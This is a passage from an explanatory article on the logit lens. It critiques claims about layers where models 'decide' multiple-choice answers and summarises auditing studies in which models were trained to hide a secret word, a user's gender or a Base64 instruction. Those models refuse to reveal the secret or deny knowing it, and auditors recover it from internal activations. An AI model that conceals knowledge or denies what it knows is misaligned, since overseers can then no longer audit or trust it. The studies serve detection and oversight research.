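In Qwen, the reading at layer 25 predicts the model's answer very well. In the other models, "decision" is too strong a word. In Granite, the letter the model eventually chose had an average rank of 1.73, so it did not yet rank first on at least 25 of the 100 questions.

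The paper's "ablations" don't test commitment either. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the number of options, replaced the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, and fine-tuned two of the models. The layer mostly stayed the same, so the pattern doesn't depend on one prompt format. But none of these experiments changes a vector during the computation to see whether later layers could still reverse the choice.

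The model may also have chosen an option earlier, in directions that the logit lens doesn't read. Layer 25 would then only turn that choice into a letter. Results with Roman numerals fit this explanation. On another dataset, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.70 after the hard decision layer to 0.72 at the end with letters, and from 0.57 to 0.77 with Roman numerals. If layer 25 chose the option and not just its label, the label style shouldn't matter so much.

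Patching could distinguish the two possibilities. One could run the model on a question it answers with B and another it answers with C, then copy the last position's vector at a given layer from the second run into the first. If the model chooses at layer 25, the answer should change to C only when the copied vector comes from layer 25 or above. If a copy from layer 20 changes it, the model chose earlier than the lens output indicates.

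Logit-lens readings bear directly on the paper's practical suggestion that developers could remove every layer after the hard decision layer (44 per cent of the layers in Llama) and keep competitive accuracy. For a one-letter answer, the readings show what the shortened model would output. Qwen would lose almost no accuracy, while Llama's would fall from 0.80 to about 0.63. Llama's accuracy could be lower still, because the paper describes the "after" figures in one place as the accuracy at the hard decision layer and in another as an average that includes later layers.

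### Finding a word the model hides

Some applications of the lens don't require evidence that the model uses the decoded prediction or is committed to it. An auditor trying to discover what a model is concealing only needs to decode it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it, then recovered the word with methods that included the logit lens.

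A larger study followed in October 2025. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model:

- One gave hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but refused to reveal it. The word appeared in neither its training data nor its prompts.
- One gave advice that fitted a user of a particular gender, but denied knowing the user's gender.
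- One followed an instruction written in Base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits, but refused to decode it.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model and had to guess the secret, with or without a list of the top logit-lens tokens from a middle layer. On ordinary prompts, such as requests for hints, the auditor could in principle guess the secret from the reply. Direct prompts were demands for the secret, which the secret-keeping model usually refused.

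| Secret and type of prompt | Auditor's score from the text alone | With logit-lens tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Word, ordinary | 42.1 | 84.0 |
| Word, direct | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Gender, ordinary | 51.8 | 68.2 |
| Gender, direct | 50.5 | 66.2 |
| Instruction, ordinary | 23.7 | 18.5 |
| Instruction, direct | 13.4 | 21.4 |

The scores for words and gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would score 50 on gender. The scores for instructions are similarity ratings from 0 to 100 for the best of five guesses.

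The lens doubled the auditor's success at identifying the secret word on ordinary prompts. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor tokens from the same model before it had learned the secret. The auditor's success fell to 19.4 per cent, which was lower than with no list at all, so the useful signal came from the secret-keeping model and not simply from having a list of plausible words.

Several conditions helped the auditor. The model needed the secret word to write its hints, so its vectors were likely to contain it. Each secret was a short, common word. The auditor was also searching specifically for a secret word, and it succeeded in 42 per cent of cases from the hints alone. On direct prompts, the model could refuse without representing the word, and the researchers explain the 4.1 per cent this way.

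In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, which biased the models' vectors towards the secrets on any text and made the lens unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the published results, they added ten times as much unrelated material. An auditor who tests a lens on a narrowly trained model could easily overestimate it for the same reason.

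The table shows that the logit lens made the auditor worse at guessing coded instructions on ordinary prompts, although the abstract says that methods of this kind consistently helped. Simpler methods did better on direct prompts. When the researchers had the model continue a user's message that was about to state the secret, the auditor scored 97.7 for gender and 96.8 for instructions, but only 7.2 for the secret word.

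### Two common misreadings

The first mistake is to read a cell as the model's understanding of the current word. At Lincroft and colleagues' workshop for philosophy students, one participant looked for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several middle layers, but the top prediction in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

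The cells predict what comes after "pilot:" in a list that pairs male words with female ones, so "steward" may be the beginning of "stewardess". The prediction may still reflect a stereotype about which word completes the pair, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model represents a pilot as a kind of steward. To learn how the model represents pilots in general, the student would need many prompts without the pattern and a comparison with other occupations.

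The same applies to "France" above "Tower". By layer 20, the vector at that position also contains information from "Eiffel", and the lens decodes it as if the model were about to predict the next token, so the result doesn't imply that the model takes "tower" to mean France.

Cywiński and colleagues also tried a method that compares vectors with the model's token embeddings instead of reading out a next-token prediction. They suggest it may be better at showing concepts active at the current position. With the coded instructions, it raised the auditor's score on ordinary prompts from 23.7 to 48.8, whereas the logit lens had lowered it. With the user's gender, it did worse than the logit lens and sometimes showed words for both genders.

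A layer can also hold information that the logit lens doesn't show, so a missing token doesn't mean that the information is missing. In Llama 2 7B, the lens shows no suitable word in the first half of the layers during translation. Yet copying the last position's vector at layer 12 is enough to change the answer from Chinese to Italian, so the vector must already contain the output language in a form that the lens doesn't turn into a word. Similarly, probes could recover the letter counts even when the model gave the wrong number.

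Before reporting that something is absent, a researcher should look further down the ranking, try a trained probe, and patch the vector. If all three find nothing, the researcher can reasonably say that the information is probably not in that vector, though it may still be elsewhere in the model. When the model with the secret word refused to answer a direct question, its vectors often showed no sign of "gold", but its parameters still contained what it needed to write a hint about gold in the next conversation.
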